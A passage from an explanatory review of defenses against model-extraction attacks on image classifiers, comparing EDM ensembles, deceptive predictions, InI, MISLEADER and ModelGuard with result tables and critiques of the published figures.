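where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and r = 0.5, an answer that is completely sure of one class comes back with 0.25 for that class and 0.083 for each of the others. The order of the classes never changes, so neither does benign accuracy.

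For a given r, this is also a transition matrix. With ten classes and r = 0.5, its diagonal entries are 0.25 and all others are 0.083. Wu and colleagues had used such a uniform matrix as a baseline, and it was a much weaker defense than a trained one. At the same noise rate, the CIFAR-10 surrogate reached 71.43% accuracy against the uniform matrix and 32.41% against the trained one.

The full Model-Guardian system returns deceptive predictions only for queries that a detector has flagged, but Yang and colleagues also tested the perturbation alone. The table compares the perturbation alone with older defenses on a CIFAR-10 model, against three data-free attacks with up to 20 million queries each. APGP is an accuracy-preserving defense from 2023.

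| Defense | Benign accuracy | DFME | DisGUIDE | QUDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.54% | 88.10% | 94.02% | 86.94% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 91.81% | 67.84% | 69.08% | 62.69% |
| MAD | 95.16% | 70.53% | 69.57% | 72.16% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 94.62% | 82.02% | 88.19% | 82.33% |
| APGP | 95.54% | 52.27% | 61.13% | 55.64% |
| Deceptive predictions, r = 0.5 | 95.54% | 53.53% | 61.15% | 53.03% |

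Adaptive Misinformation performs worst, although synthetic images should be the easiest to recognise as out-of-distribution (OOD). The large query budget may explain this. Kariyappa and Qureshi acknowledged that an attacker with far more queries could collect enough true answers, and the 20 million queries here are 400 times the budget in their experiments. Reverse sigmoid is supposed to preserve accuracy, but it lowers benign accuracy by 3.73 points, which is consistent with the label changes that Lee and colleagues had already measured.

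Deceptive predictions reduce surrogate accuracy by about 33 points without reducing benign accuracy, as does APGP. Larger values of r add little further protection. The drawback is distortion, since lowering the confidence of an answer from 1 to 0.25 produces an L1 distance of 1.5.

These results probably overstate the protection. The perturbation is a linear formula, and an attacker can infer r from almost any confident answer, because the defense returns the same value for every class with a true probability near zero. All the attackers in these experiments also trained on probabilities, including DFMS, an attack designed for hard labels, whose surrogate accuracy fell from 91.24% to 62.07%. An attacker who ran DFMS on the top labels, as intended, would receive the same labels with and without the defense.

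## How does EDM work, and how much surrogate accuracy does it remove?

The Ensemble of Diverse Models (EDM) puts several models behind the prediction interface, whereas most of the defenses above change the probabilities computed by a single model. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021), in *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, train these models to agree on ordinary inputs and disagree on OOD inputs. A secret function of each input selects which model's prediction is returned.

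If EDM protects a classifier of bird species, a customer who sends a photo of a sparrow gets "sparrow" from whichever model answers, because all of the models have learned the task. An attacker who sends photos of furniture might get "heron" for one chair and "wren" for the next, because two different models answered. A surrogate normally copies its target well because similar inputs get similar answers, which lets it predict the target's answers to inputs the attacker never sent. EDM removes this regularity from the attacker's inputs but keeps it for customers' inputs.

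Kariyappa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem with two classes of points on a plane. When the target is a single linear model, an attacker can query points far from the training data and still recover nearly the same dividing line. They then replace the target with two models that both separate the training data but give different predictions elsewhere, and switch between them from point to point. A surrogate trained on those predictions learns no meaningful boundary.

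### Training the models to disagree

The provider trains all N models together on two sets of data. One is the labelled training set for the task. The other is an auxiliary set of unlabelled images from elsewhere, which stands in for the attacker's queries, since the provider can't know in advance what the attacker will send. Training minimises

L = (1/N) · Σᵢ CE(fᵢ(x), y) + λ · DivLoss(f₁(x̃), …, f_N(x̃)),

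averaged over both sets. Here x is a training image with label y, x̃ is an auxiliary image, CE is the cross-entropy loss, and λ sets how much disagreement counts relative to accuracy. The first term is the ordinary classification loss, averaged over the models.

The second term needs a measure of disagreement. Kariyappa and colleagues treat each model's probabilities as a vector and compare two models by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine is 1 if the two answers are identical and 0 if the models put their probability on entirely different classes. The coherence of the ensemble is the highest cosine among all pairs of models:

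coherence = max cos(fₐ(x̃), f_b(x̃)), over all pairs a ≠ b.

Suppose three models answer a query with (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Every pair has a cosine of 0.26, so the coherence is 0.26. If the third model answers (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) instead, it nearly matches the first, and the coherence rises to 0.99, even though the second model still disagrees with both. Low coherence therefore means no two models give nearly the same answer.

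The maximum is awkward to train on because it isn't smooth. It depends on one pair at a time and switches abruptly when another pair becomes the closest. The diversity loss replaces it with a smooth formula that includes every pair:

DivLoss = log Σ exp(cos(fₐ(x̃), f_b(x̃))), summed over all pairs a < b.

In the example, this loss is 1.36 when all three models differ and 1.70 when the third nearly copies the first. It only loosely approximates the maximum, because the cosine of two probability vectors lies between 0 and 1. Each exponential therefore lies between 1 and 2.72, so the closest pair counts at most 2.72 times as much as any other. In practice, the loss pushes all pairs apart at once.

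The paper misstates the lower bound of this loss. Five models form ten pairs, so the printed formula can't go below log 10, or about 2.30, which is its value when every pair has a cosine of 0. The appendix gives the lower bound as 0 and reports that training reduced the loss to 0 with a negligible drop in benign accuracy. The researchers may have meant coherence, which does have a lower bound of 0, or their code may subtract the constant. The method itself is unaffected, because a constant makes no difference to training.

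Complete disagreement among five models also requires at least five classes, because their pairwise cosines are all 0 only if each model assigns probability to classes that the others give zero probability. The datasets in the paper have ten or more classes. On a task with two classes, at most two models could disagree completely.

### Choosing which model answers

If the provider picked a model at random for every query, the attacker could send the same image many times and average the answers. EDM instead computes the choice from the image, so the same image always goes to the same model. A hash function H turns the image into a whole number, and the index of the model is

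index = 1 + (H(x) mod N).

The hash has to stay secret, and it has to stay the same when someone rotates, shifts or brightens the image a little. A cryptographic hash wouldn't work because changing one pixel gives a completely different number. An attacker could then send several barely altered copies of a photo, reach several models, and average their answers.

Kariyappa and colleagues build such a hash from a small neural network, f_H, trained on an unrelated task with M classes. For the CIFAR and flower classifiers, that task is recognising digits in photographs of house numbers. When f_H classifies a photo of a lamp as a 7, the answer is meaningless, but a slightly rotated lamp will usually come out as a 7 too, and the hash needs nothing more. The formula also splits each class into m levels of confidence:

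H(x) = m · c + ⌊m · (M · p − 1) / (M − 1)⌋,

where c is the top class of f_H, counted from 0, p is the probability of that class, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. (The published formula has the hash itself where p stands here, which would be circular. The researchers must mean the output of f_H.)

The experiments use M = 10, m = 2 and N = 5. If f_H puts an image in class 7 with probability 0.9, the rounded term is ⌊1.78⌋ = 1, and the hash is 2 · 7 + 1 = 15. Dividing 15 by 5 leaves no remainder, so EDM returns model 1's prediction. If the probability is 0.5, the rounded term is ⌊0.89⌋ = 0, the hash is 14, and the remainder is 4, so EDM returns model 5's prediction.

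Splitting the classes spreads queries more evenly over the five models but makes the hash less stable, so Kariyappa and colleagues keep m small. With m = 2, an alteration that moves the confidence of f_H across 0.55 can send the query to a different model even if the class stays the same. They also tested the hash on randomly altered versions of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. It sent more of them to the same model than a standard image hash or the cryptographic hash SHA-1 did.

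### Perturbation, detection or neither

Kariyappa and colleagues present EDM as the first defense that doesn't rely on perturbing predictions. They define a perturbation-based defense as one that computes an answer y and returns y + δ. EDM instead answers every query with the unaltered output of a model trained for the task.

Other researchers classify EDM in several ways. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) discusses EDM together with perturbation-based defenses and says it introduces randomness into the predictions, although the hash makes the choice of model deterministic. *SAME* (2023) describes diverse ensembles as a way to detect malicious samples, and *D-ADD* lists EDM among the defenses that have a detector. EDM also fits well under model modification, which Zhao and colleagues count, along with data perturbation, as prevention rather than detection.

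EDM is mislabeled as a detection defense, since it computes no suspicion score, has no threshold and flags no one. It applies the same procedure to every query, whether the query comes from a customer or an attacker. *DiMEx* (2026) builds a detector from the same idea. It compares the top label of a main model with the top labels of several smaller models and treats an input as suspicious when too few of them agree. EDM does not make this comparison because only one of its models processes each query.

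EDM has the same purpose as the perturbation-based defenses and the same measures of success, surrogate accuracy and benign accuracy. It therefore belongs with them in any comparison with detectors, even though it isn't a perturbation in the narrow sense of adding δ.

### Results against KnockoffNets

Kariyappa and colleagues tested ensembles of five models on five datasets, including FashionMNIST (small grey images of clothing) and Flowers-17 (photographs of 17 kinds of flower). The attacker could make 50,000 queries and trained a surrogate with the same architecture as the target model. They chose λ so that benign accuracy would fall by less than half a percentage point. It fell most on CIFAR-10, from 94.83% to 94.35%, and changed by less than a tenth of a point on the other four datasets.

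The table shows the surrogate accuracy that KnockoffNets reached with and without EDM.

| Target's task | Attacker's images | No defense, soft labels | EDM, soft labels | No defense, hard labels | EDM, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 90.18% | 51.34% | 61.20% | 41.25% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 34.76% | 15.28% | 28.60% | 15.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.39% | 68.50% | 73.64% | 54.98% |
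| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 53.04% | 41.16% | 28.50% | 24.69% |
| Flowers-17 | Indoor-67 | 69.85% | 30.15% | 56.25% | 28.68% |

With soft labels, EDM lowers surrogate accuracy by 12 to 40 points. The paper's headline figure of 39.7 points comes from Flowers-17. On CIFAR-10, the reduction is 16.9 points, and the surrogate still has 73% of the target model's accuracy, so it has clearly learned the task, though it would be a poor substitute for the service.

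The attack behind the headline figure used fewer queries than its budget allowed. The queries for Flowers-17 came from Indoor-67, a collection of 15,620 images of interior scenes, and the researchers stopped each attack when its images ran out. Doubling the budget to 100,000 therefore didn't change the Flowers-17 results. The other attacks couldn't grow much either, because the largest collection had 70,000 images. On CIFAR-100, the extra images raised the surrogate's accuracy by 3.4 points against EDM and by 0.7 against the undefended model. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate against EDM lost about a point. These runs are weak evidence of how well EDM would work against an attacker with millions of queries.

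A larger surrogate network didn't help the attacker much. Its accuracy was within 2.3 points of the original surrogate's on four of the datasets. On Flowers-17 it dropped to 9.93%, possibly because the larger network, unlike the original, started without pre-trained weights.

### Compared with returning only labels

A provider could also return hard labels without using EDM. On CIFAR-100, this limits surrogate accuracy to 28.50%, compared with 41.16% when EDM returns probabilities. A provider that can do either would do better to return hard labels, which also requires no ensemble.

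On the other four datasets, EDM with soft labels lowers surrogate accuracy more than plain hard labels do, even though customers still receive probabilities. The difference is 5 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on MNIST, 13 on FashionMNIST and 26 on Flowers-17.

EDM also helps when the service returns only hard labels, unlike the accuracy-preserving defenses, which offer no protection once the attacker discards the probabilities. EDM's models disagree about the top class on OOD inputs, so the labels are unreliable too. Adding EDM to a label-only service lowers surrogate accuracy by another 18.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 27.6 on Flowers-17, but only 3.8 on CIFAR-100. EDM may have less accuracy to remove on CIFAR-100 because the labels alone already give the attacker little.

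### Attacks that stay close to the training data

EDM depends on the attacker's inputs being out of distribution. JBDA's queries are slightly altered images from the task, so the five models mostly agree on them. Against this attack, EDM lowered surrogate accuracy with soft labels from 88.48% to 79.04% on MNIST, from 73.28% to 72.34% on FashionMNIST and from 22.03% to 22.01% on CIFAR-10. With JBRAND, the random-target variant, surrogate accuracy on FashionMNIST rose slightly under EDM, from 73.27% to 74.17%.

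The choice of attack hardly matters for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because JBDA produces useless classifiers there anyway, but it matters a great deal for FashionMNIST and MNIST. An attacker with a few real images of clothing wouldn't use KnockoffNets against the FashionMNIST model, since JBDA works about twice as well even without a defense. The best FashionMNIST surrogate has 73.28% accuracy without EDM and 74.17% with it. On MNIST, the best surrogate has 90.18% accuracy without EDM and 79.04% with it, so EDM removes 11 points instead of 39 once the attacker can pick the method. The large reductions for these two datasets apply only to an attacker who has no images of the task.

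### How much comes from the disagreement

Kariyappa and colleagues tested whether switching between five models would lower a surrogate's accuracy even if the models weren't trained to give different predictions. They attacked an ordinary five-model ensemble that used the same hash but not the diversity loss.

| Target's task | Single model | Ordinary ensemble | EDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.18% | 88.04% | 51.34% |
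| FashionMNIST | 34.76% | 30.11% | 15.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.39% | 84.25% | 68.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.04% | 50.44% | 41.16% |
| Flowers-17 | 69.85% | 54.78% | 30.15% |

On CIFAR-10, switching between models alone removes about one point of surrogate accuracy, and the diversity loss removes nearly 16 more. Flowers-17 is the exception, where switching accounts for 15 of the 40 points removed, apparently because independently trained flower classifiers already disagree often about the photos of rooms used as queries.

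The researchers also found that coherence on the attacker's queries was much lower for EDM than for the ordinary ensemble. They take this as evidence that disagreement learned on auxiliary images generalises to unseen OOD images. For the CIFAR tasks, however, the auxiliary images came from Tiny Images, which is also the source of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The provider therefore trained on the same sort of images that the attacker later sent, which a real provider can't count on.

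The paper also compares EDM with Adaptive Misinformation, an earlier defense that gives false answers to low-confidence queries. At equal benign accuracy, the KnockoffNets surrogate was less accurate against EDM than against Adaptive Misinformation on four datasets: 51.34% versus 83.5% on MNIST, 15.28% versus 27.5% on FashionMNIST, 68.50% versus 77.2% on CIFAR-10, and 41.16% versus 51% on CIFAR-100. On Flowers-17, the surrogate was more accurate against EDM, at 30.15% versus 27.2%.

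*D-ADD* repeats these ten figures in its own comparison of defenses, but next to different results for the undefended models. As a result, the CIFAR-100 surrogate scores higher against Adaptive Misinformation (51.0%) than without any defense (49.31%). On Flowers-17, EDM appears to remove 52 points instead of 40, because the undefended surrogate scores 82.35% in this table. The table doesn't independently confirm the 2021 results, and subtracting one column from another doesn't measure EDM's effect.

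### Averaging the models' answers

An attacker who could average the answers of all five models would get a smooth target again. The hash is meant to prevent this, and Kariyappa and colleagues tested whether it does. Their attacker sent five versions of each image, with random changes to position, size, shape and colours, and trained the surrogate on the average of the five answers, which takes five times as many queries.

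On CIFAR-100, the surrogate's accuracy rose from 41.16% to 50.98%, about two points short of the undefended 53.04%. On Flowers-17 it rose from 30.15% to 54.78%, which restores 62% of what EDM had removed, and on MNIST it rose from 51.34% to 72.00%. However, the FashionMNIST surrogate stayed at about 15%, and the CIFAR-10 surrogate fell from 68.50% to 63.89%, presumably because the alterations made more answers wrong than the averaging corrected.

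The researchers conclude that EDM is effective against adaptive attacks because the surrogate always stays below its undefended accuracy. This conclusion is generous for CIFAR-100, where the remaining protection is smaller than the effect of many ordinary changes to the attack set-up. They also argue that the extra queries make the attack costly and easier to detect. Both points are reasonable, but detecting the attack would require a detector, which EDM doesn't have.

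### What the provider pays

EDM trains five models here, so training takes five times as much compute as it would for one. *SAME* gives this as its main objection to such ensembles. Storage also grows fivefold, although Kariyappa and colleagues point out that a data centre already runs many machines for the same service and can put a different model on each.

EDM should add little computation per query, since only the chosen model has to run. For CIFAR-10, the hash network adds about 2.5%. However, *Isolation and Induction* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2023) analyses the official code and finds that it runs all five models one after another on each batch of queries, so a batch takes about five times as long. That seems to be a fault of the implementation. A service could compute the hashes first and send each image only to its own model, as the data-centre arrangement would do.

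As with Adaptive Misinformation, benign accuracy doesn't capture a drawback for customers with unusual images. If the models disagree about a photo, the customer gets the confident answer of whichever model the hash picks. A second photo of the same object might go to another model and get a different class.

### A re-test with different queries

Guo and colleagues re-tested EDM, training and attacking the models afresh. They used a larger network, ResNet-18, for all target models and again allowed 50,000 queries. The attacker queried the MNIST model with handwritten letters instead of clothing, and the FashionMNIST model with handwritten characters from EMNIST, a larger collection. The queries for the CIFAR models were the same as in 2021, but the auxiliary images for training EDM came from TinyImageNet instead of Tiny Images.

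The re-test also included MAD, Adaptive Misinformation and Isolation and Induction (InI), the researchers' own defense. The table gives the surrogate accuracy of KnockoffNets.

| Target's task | Labels | None | MAD | Adaptive Misinformation | EDM | InI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Soft | 99.39% | 99.31% | 98.58% | 98.90% | 89.02% |
| | Hard | 98.84% | 99.05% | 97.14% | 97.44% | 95.90% |
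| FashionMNIST | Soft | 71.58% | 68.84% | 20.77% | 21.42% | 20.12% |
| | Hard | 57.95% | 44.61% | 14.23% | 15.90% | 10.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | Soft | 79.55% | 70.31% | 75.32% | 72.30% | 69.54% |
| | Hard | 69.60% | 65.07% | 63.08% | 62.31% | 60.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | Soft | 50.89% | 37.36% | 24.07% | 43.78% | 9.71% |
| | Hard | 27.44% | 18.58% | 15.99% | 20.52% | 22.01% |

With soft labels on MNIST, EDM removed 39 points of surrogate accuracy in 2021 but only half a point here. Letters consist of the same kinds of pen stroke as digits, so they are a far better source of queries than clothing, and digit classifiers probably agree on them more often. On FashionMNIST, the reduction grew from 19 to 50 points because handwritten characters gave a much better surrogate of the undefended model than MNIST digits had.

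The CIFAR results are the most informative because the queries didn't change. With soft labels, EDM's reduction in surrogate accuracy fell from 16.9 to 7.3 points on CIFAR-10 and from 11.9 to 7.1 on CIFAR-100. The different auxiliary images may explain part of the drop, if training on images so similar to the attacker's helped the 2021 ensembles. The architecture also changed, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

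In this re-test, hard labels alone protect both CIFAR models better than EDM with soft labels, by nearly 3 points of surrogate accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 16 on CIFAR-100. Adding EDM to hard labels removes about 7 more points on each. EDM lowered benign accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.63% to 75.38%, a loss of 1.25 points compared with 0.04 in the original 2021 experiments. With soft labels, EDM now loses 0.18 points of benign accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 0.05 on CIFAR-10 for each point of surrogate accuracy it removes.

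EDM still lowers surrogate accuracy more than Adaptive Misinformation does on CIFAR-10, but no longer on CIFAR-100. There, the surrogate reaches 43.78% against EDM and 24.07% against Adaptive Misinformation.

EDM was again largely ineffective against JBDA. On CIFAR-10, JBDA's surrogate reached 26.19% accuracy without a defense and 25.86% with EDM. On MNIST, its accuracy rose from 73.00% to 79.34% with EDM, whereas it had dropped by 9 points in the 2021 experiments. Neither paper reports how much these figures vary between repeated runs, so differences of this size may be partly due to chance.

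### One network instead of five

InI aims for the same result as EDM with a single network that needs no hash and no extra computation per query. During training, the provider runs a stand-in for the attacker's surrogate alongside the target model and minimises

L = L_ben + γ₁ · L_iso + γ₂ · L_ind.

The first term, L_ben, is the ordinary classification loss on the training data. The factors γ₁ and γ₂ weight the two defensive terms.

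The isolation loss, L_iso, is the cosine of the angle between two training steps for the stand-in, one computed from an image's true label and the other from the target model's answer. Lowering it makes the target model's answers push the stand-in in the wrong direction. MAD has the same aim but searches for a misleading answer to every query, while InI trains the target model once to give such answers.

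The induction loss, L_ind, applies to auxiliary OOD images. It measures how much the target model's probabilities differ from the stand-in's, and adds a penalty on the size of the training step that this difference would cause. When the loss is low, the target model answers OOD queries with roughly what the stand-in already predicts, so an attacker has little to gain from training on those answers. EDM trains without a stand-in and only requires its models to differ from one another.

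Guo and colleagues found that the gradients of the three loss terms often conflicted. When the target model is accurate, its outputs on training images are close to the true labels, so the two training steps that L_iso is supposed to separate are nearly the same. The team used PCGrad, a standard technique, to remove the conflicting part of each gradient before every update. On CIFAR-10 with soft labels, isolation alone lowered surrogate accuracy from 79.55% to 75.21%, induction alone to 78.35%, and the full method to 69.54%.

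InI's most impressive result is limiting the surrogate to 9.71% accuracy on CIFAR-100, but an attacker can avoid most of this effect by discarding the probabilities. The surrogate then reaches 22.01%, compared with 27.44% when an undefended model returns only labels. EDM does slightly better on this dataset when the provider returns only labels, limiting the surrogate to 20.52%. On CIFAR-10, InI beats EDM whether the provider returns probabilities or only labels, and it lowers benign accuracy by about the same amount.

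### Dropping the assumption about OOD queries

InI still needs auxiliary images that resemble the attacker's, and it does little against JBDA on most datasets. MISLEADER (2025) drops the assumption that attackers send OOD inputs. It approximates their queries with altered versions of the provider's training images, and uses these to prepare for both attacks that use real images and attacks that generate their own.

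MISLEADER's training solves two nested problems. In the inner problem, the attacker trains the best possible surrogate on the provider's answers. In the outer problem, the provider adjusts those answers to make the surrogate as poor as possible while keeping answers to ordinary inputs close to the original ones. Like EDM, MISLEADER uses an ensemble, but its members are distilled models (models trained to imitate the original) with different architectures.

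EDM can give arbitrary answers to photos of furniture because customers of a bird classifier rarely send any. An attacker who sends photos of birds poses a harder problem than the one EDM addresses. The provider wants its answers to be useless for training, but customers send the same kind of image and need useful answers. Guo and colleagues consider theft generally inevitable when the attacker's images are close enough to the task and the query budget is large enough.

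## Can an attacker undo the perturbation?

Most attackers in the tests above train directly on the perturbed answers or reduce them to top labels first. A more careful attacker would try to recover the target model's original answers. If that works, customers still receive distorted probabilities, but the distortion no longer protects the model.

Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, designed a defense around this threat. (It has no connection with the similarly named Model-Guardian.) They describe an attack on a perturbed service as a chain:

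y → ŷ = p(y) → ỹ = r(ŷ) → surrogate.

The target model computes the clean answer y, and the provider's perturbation p turns it into the returned answer ŷ. The attacker applies a recovery function r to ŷ to get an estimate ỹ of the clean answer, then trains the surrogate on ỹ. If the attacker trains on the returned answers unchanged, then r(ŷ) = ŷ.

Tang and colleagues assume a strong attacker who knows how the perturbation works, can apply it to any clean answer, and can send unlimited queries. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2023) had already found in *D-DAE* that recovering the clean answers greatly weakens several published defenses. Later papers, including *QUEEN* (2024) and *Neural Honeytrace* (2025), make the same assumptions about the attacker. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark for language models, the attacker also rewrites the protected answers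 before training on them.

### The best possible recovery

Several clean answers may fit the same returned answer. Suppose that, given what the attacker has received, the clean probability of "cat" is a random quantity Y with mean μ. If the attacker guesses g, the expected squared error is

E[(g − Y)²] = Var(Y) + (g − μ)².

The guess affects only the second term, which is zero when g = μ. The best recovery under squared error is the average of all clean answers that fit the returned one, weighted by how likely each is. If the only clean answers that fit are 0.60 and 0.90, and they are equally likely, the best guess is 0.75, with an expected squared error of 0.0225. Guessing either 0.60 or 0.90 would double that error. No guess can reduce the variance term, so a defense against recovery has to make it large.

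If the provider adds fresh zero-mean noise to every answer, the attacker can remove most of it by sending the same image many times and averaging the results. Averaging a hundred answers reduces the noise's standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.02. If the noise has a nonzero mean, averaging leaves an offset, but the offset is a fixed function of the clean answer, so the attacker can treat it like any other known perturbation. Tang and colleagues therefore exclude random perturbations from their analysis.

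If a provider always gives the same altered answer to the same image, as EDM does, an attacker gains nothing by repeating the query but can still average the answers to slightly modified copies of the image.

### Why some perturbations hide nothing

Take a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs, so that its probability for "cat", y, determines the whole answer. One possible defense shrinks every answer towards one half:

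ŷ = 0.5 + (y − 0.5) / 5.

The perturbation changes a clean 0.90 to 0.58, an L1 distance of 0.64. That is a large distortion, but each clean answer produces a different returned answer, so the attacker can recover every clean answer exactly by computing y = 0.5 + 5 · (ŷ − 0.5).

Suppose the provider instead returns 0.80 whenever y lies between 0.70 and 0.90. The L1 distance is at most 0.20, yet an attacker who receives 0.80 can't tell 0.72 from 0.88, even with unlimited queries and a full description of the defense. If all values in the range are equally likely, the best guess is 0.80 and the expected squared error is 0.2² / 12, or 0.0033.

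The size of the distortion is thus a poor guide to how hard it is to undo. The deceptive predictions in Model-Guardian are one-to-one, like the shrinking formula, and EMMA's noise transition matrix is too if it has an inverse. An attacker who knew the three-class matrix given earlier could multiply the returned answer (0.44, 0.21, 0.35) by its inverse to recover (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). A real attacker would have to estimate the matrix first, so such a defense depends on keeping the matrix secret.

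### What the defender maximises

ModelGuard tries to make the recovered answers as wrong as possible while keeping the returned ones useful. For each query, the provider chooses ŷ to maximise the loss L(ỹ, y) between the recovered and the clean answer, under three constraints:

- ‖ŷ − y‖₁ ≤ ε, so the L1 distortion stays within a budget;
- argmax ŷ = argmax y, so the top label doesn't change;
- Σₖ ŷₖ = 1 and every ŷₖ ≥ 0, so the answer is still a valid set of probabilities.

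The provider can't solve this directly because ỹ depends on a recovery that only the attacker knows. Tang and colleagues built two versions of ModelGuard that make opposite assumptions about that recovery.

ModelGuard-W assumes a weak attacker, who trains on roughly what the service returns. The provider then only has to move the returned answer ŷ far from the clean answer y. The exact objective is hard to optimise, so Tang and colleagues swap the two answers in the cross-entropy loss and minimise Σₖ ŷₖ log yₖ instead. This is linear in ŷ, so standard linear programming can solve it.

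In a three-class task, the solution moves probability from the most likely class to the least likely one. With ε = 0.60, (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) becomes (0.60, 0.07, 0.33), and an attacker who knows the rule can move the 0.30 back. The rule turns different answers into the same output only when the top class is about to lose first place. For example, (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) both become (0.40, 0.20, 0.40), a tie that the provider has to break in favour of class 1.

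### Limiting every possible recovery

ModelGuard-S assumes the strongest attacker, who uses the best recovery there is. Tang and colleagues prove that for any recovery r,

E‖r(Ŷ) − Y‖² ≥ (NC / 2πe) · exp((2 / NC) · h(Y | Ŷ)).

Y denotes the clean answers to all N queries, Ŷ the returned answers, and C the number of classes. The conditional entropy h(Y | Ŷ) measures how uncertain the attacker remains about the clean answers after seeing the returned ones.

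The proof starts from the variance that remains after the best guess. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance, so high remaining entropy requires high remaining variance. In the cat example, where y is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.70 and 0.90, h is log 0.2 and the bound for this one number is 0.2² / 2πe, or 0.0023, while the true minimum is 0.0033. Tang and colleagues' proof implies that the best recovery achieves the bound only when the remaining uncertainty is Gaussian, but their conference slides state that it achieves the bound without mentioning this condition.

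The formula also needs a small correction. The probabilities in an answer add up to one, so the others determine the last. If the formula counts all C probabilities, the entropy is minus infinity and the bound is zero for every defense. Counting only C − 1 of them fixes this. The bound is then still zero, as it should be, for a smooth one-to-one map like the shrinking formula, but positive for a map that merges whole ranges of answers.

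To keep the conditional entropy high, the provider should return answers that carry as little information about the clean ones as the distortion budget allows. This is a form of lossy compression, and ModelGuard-S uses a standard technique for it, quantisation, which replaces many nearby values with a single representative. The service keeps an ordered list of representatives for each top label. For each clean answer, it returns the first representative on the list within distance ε. If there is none, it adds the clean answer to the end of the list and returns it unaltered.

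Suppose ε = 0.60 and the first answer for class 1 is (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), which becomes the first representative. The next answer, (0.45, 0.30, 0.25), is 0.50 away, so the service returns (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) again. A third answer, (0.38, 0.26, 0.36), is 0.64 away from the first representative, so it joins the list as a new one. If the attacker then sends the second image again, its clean answer is only 0.22 from the new representative, but the service still returns the old one because it comes first in the list.

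Always choosing the nearest representative would have changed the answer to that image, and the attacker could have inferred from the change that the clean answer lies where the old and new groups meet. Tang and colleagues measured this leak by sending 50,000 queries twice to a nearest-representative version. On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, 2,335 answers changed, and averaging each pair cut the attacker's mean recovery error on those answers from 0.300 to 0.193. Because fewer than 5% of the answers changed, Tang and colleagues expected little effect on surrogate accuracy and did not report the effect.

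### Surrogate accuracy after recovery

Tang and colleagues attacked four target models with KnockoffNets, using 50,000 queries each. The Caltech256 and CUB200 models were ResNet50 networks with 85.67% and 82.19% accuracy, and the queries were ImageNet photographs. The CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 models were VGG16 networks with 75.11% and 93.70% accuracy, and the queries came from TinyImageNet. Every surrogate had the same architecture as its target and started from the same ImageNet weights.

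The distortion budget was ε = 1.0, and reverse sigmoid was set to keep its largest distortion near that value. Adaptive Misinformation's largest distortion can't be controlled this way, and it distorted some answers by the maximum of 2. It also lowered benign accuracy by about one point, whereas the other defenses never changed the top label. "Rounding" in the table means returning each probability to one decimal place.

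The researchers approximated the best recovery with a large lookup table that pairs clean answers with their perturbed versions. For each returned answer, the attacker finds the matching entries and averages their clean answers. The results table shows surrogate accuracy when the attacker trains on the returned answers and when it trains on the recovered ones.

| Defense | Caltech256, returned | Caltech256, recovered | CUB200, returned | CUB200, recovered | CIFAR-100, returned | CIFAR-100, recovered |
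|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.00% | 83.00% | 71.28% | 71.28% | 65.96% | 65.96% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 76.92% | 82.81% | 57.71% | 71.35% | 62.80% | 65.44% |
| MAD | 66.20% | 82.80% | 49.90% | 71.16% | 59.37% | 65.25% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 76.22% | 82.78% | 52.09% | 71.61% | 63.45% | 65.59% |
| Rounding | 79.53% | 81.76% | 63.27% | 66.33% | 63.59% | 64.83% |
| ModelGuard-W | 56.02% | 80.83% | 32.14% | 67.69% | 53.09% | 62.54% |
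| ModelGuard-S | 71.72% | 75.17% | 52.97% | 55.56% | 57.52% | 58.67% |
| Hard labels only | 72.47% | 68.31% | 49.10% | 33.76% | 55.54% | 57.15% |

On CUB200, MAD lowers surrogate accuracy by 21.4 points when the attacker trains directly on the perturbed answers, but by only 0.1 points when the attacker first tries to recover the original answers. Recovery reduces the loss from 39.1 points to 3.6 under ModelGuard-W, and from 18.3 to 15.7 under ModelGuard-S. Like ModelGuard-S, rounding merges different answers into one, but the groups it merges are so small that the attacker loses little accuracy.

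On CUB200, an attacker who keeps only the top labels gets a surrogate accuracy of 49.10%, while one who undoes the perturbation gets the soft-label accuracy of 71.28%. If the attacker can undo MAD, a provider would therefore be 22 points worse off returning perturbed probabilities than returning only labels.

ModelGuard-S protects a model about as well as returning only hard labels. Under the strongest attack tested on each defense, surrogate accuracy was 75.17% with ModelGuard-S versus 75.81% with hard labels on Caltech256, 55.56% versus 53.33% on CUB200, and 59.74% versus 61.19% on CIFAR-100. The strongest attack on hard labels averages the labels of three altered copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, hardly any defense helped. The best surrogate reached 87.86% without a defense and 85.36% with ModelGuard-S, because an attacker needs little more than labels to learn ten classes.

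Unlike hard labels, ModelGuard-S gives customers a usable confidence score. Tang and colleagues measured how well the highest probability in an answer separates images that belong to the task from unrelated ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ModelGuard-S scored at least 0.8 for budgets up to 0.75 and, in most cases, at least 0.7 for budgets up to 1.5, while hard labels always score 0.5. ModelGuard-S also adds almost no time per query, unlike MAD and ModelGuard-W.

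### How much help the recovery had

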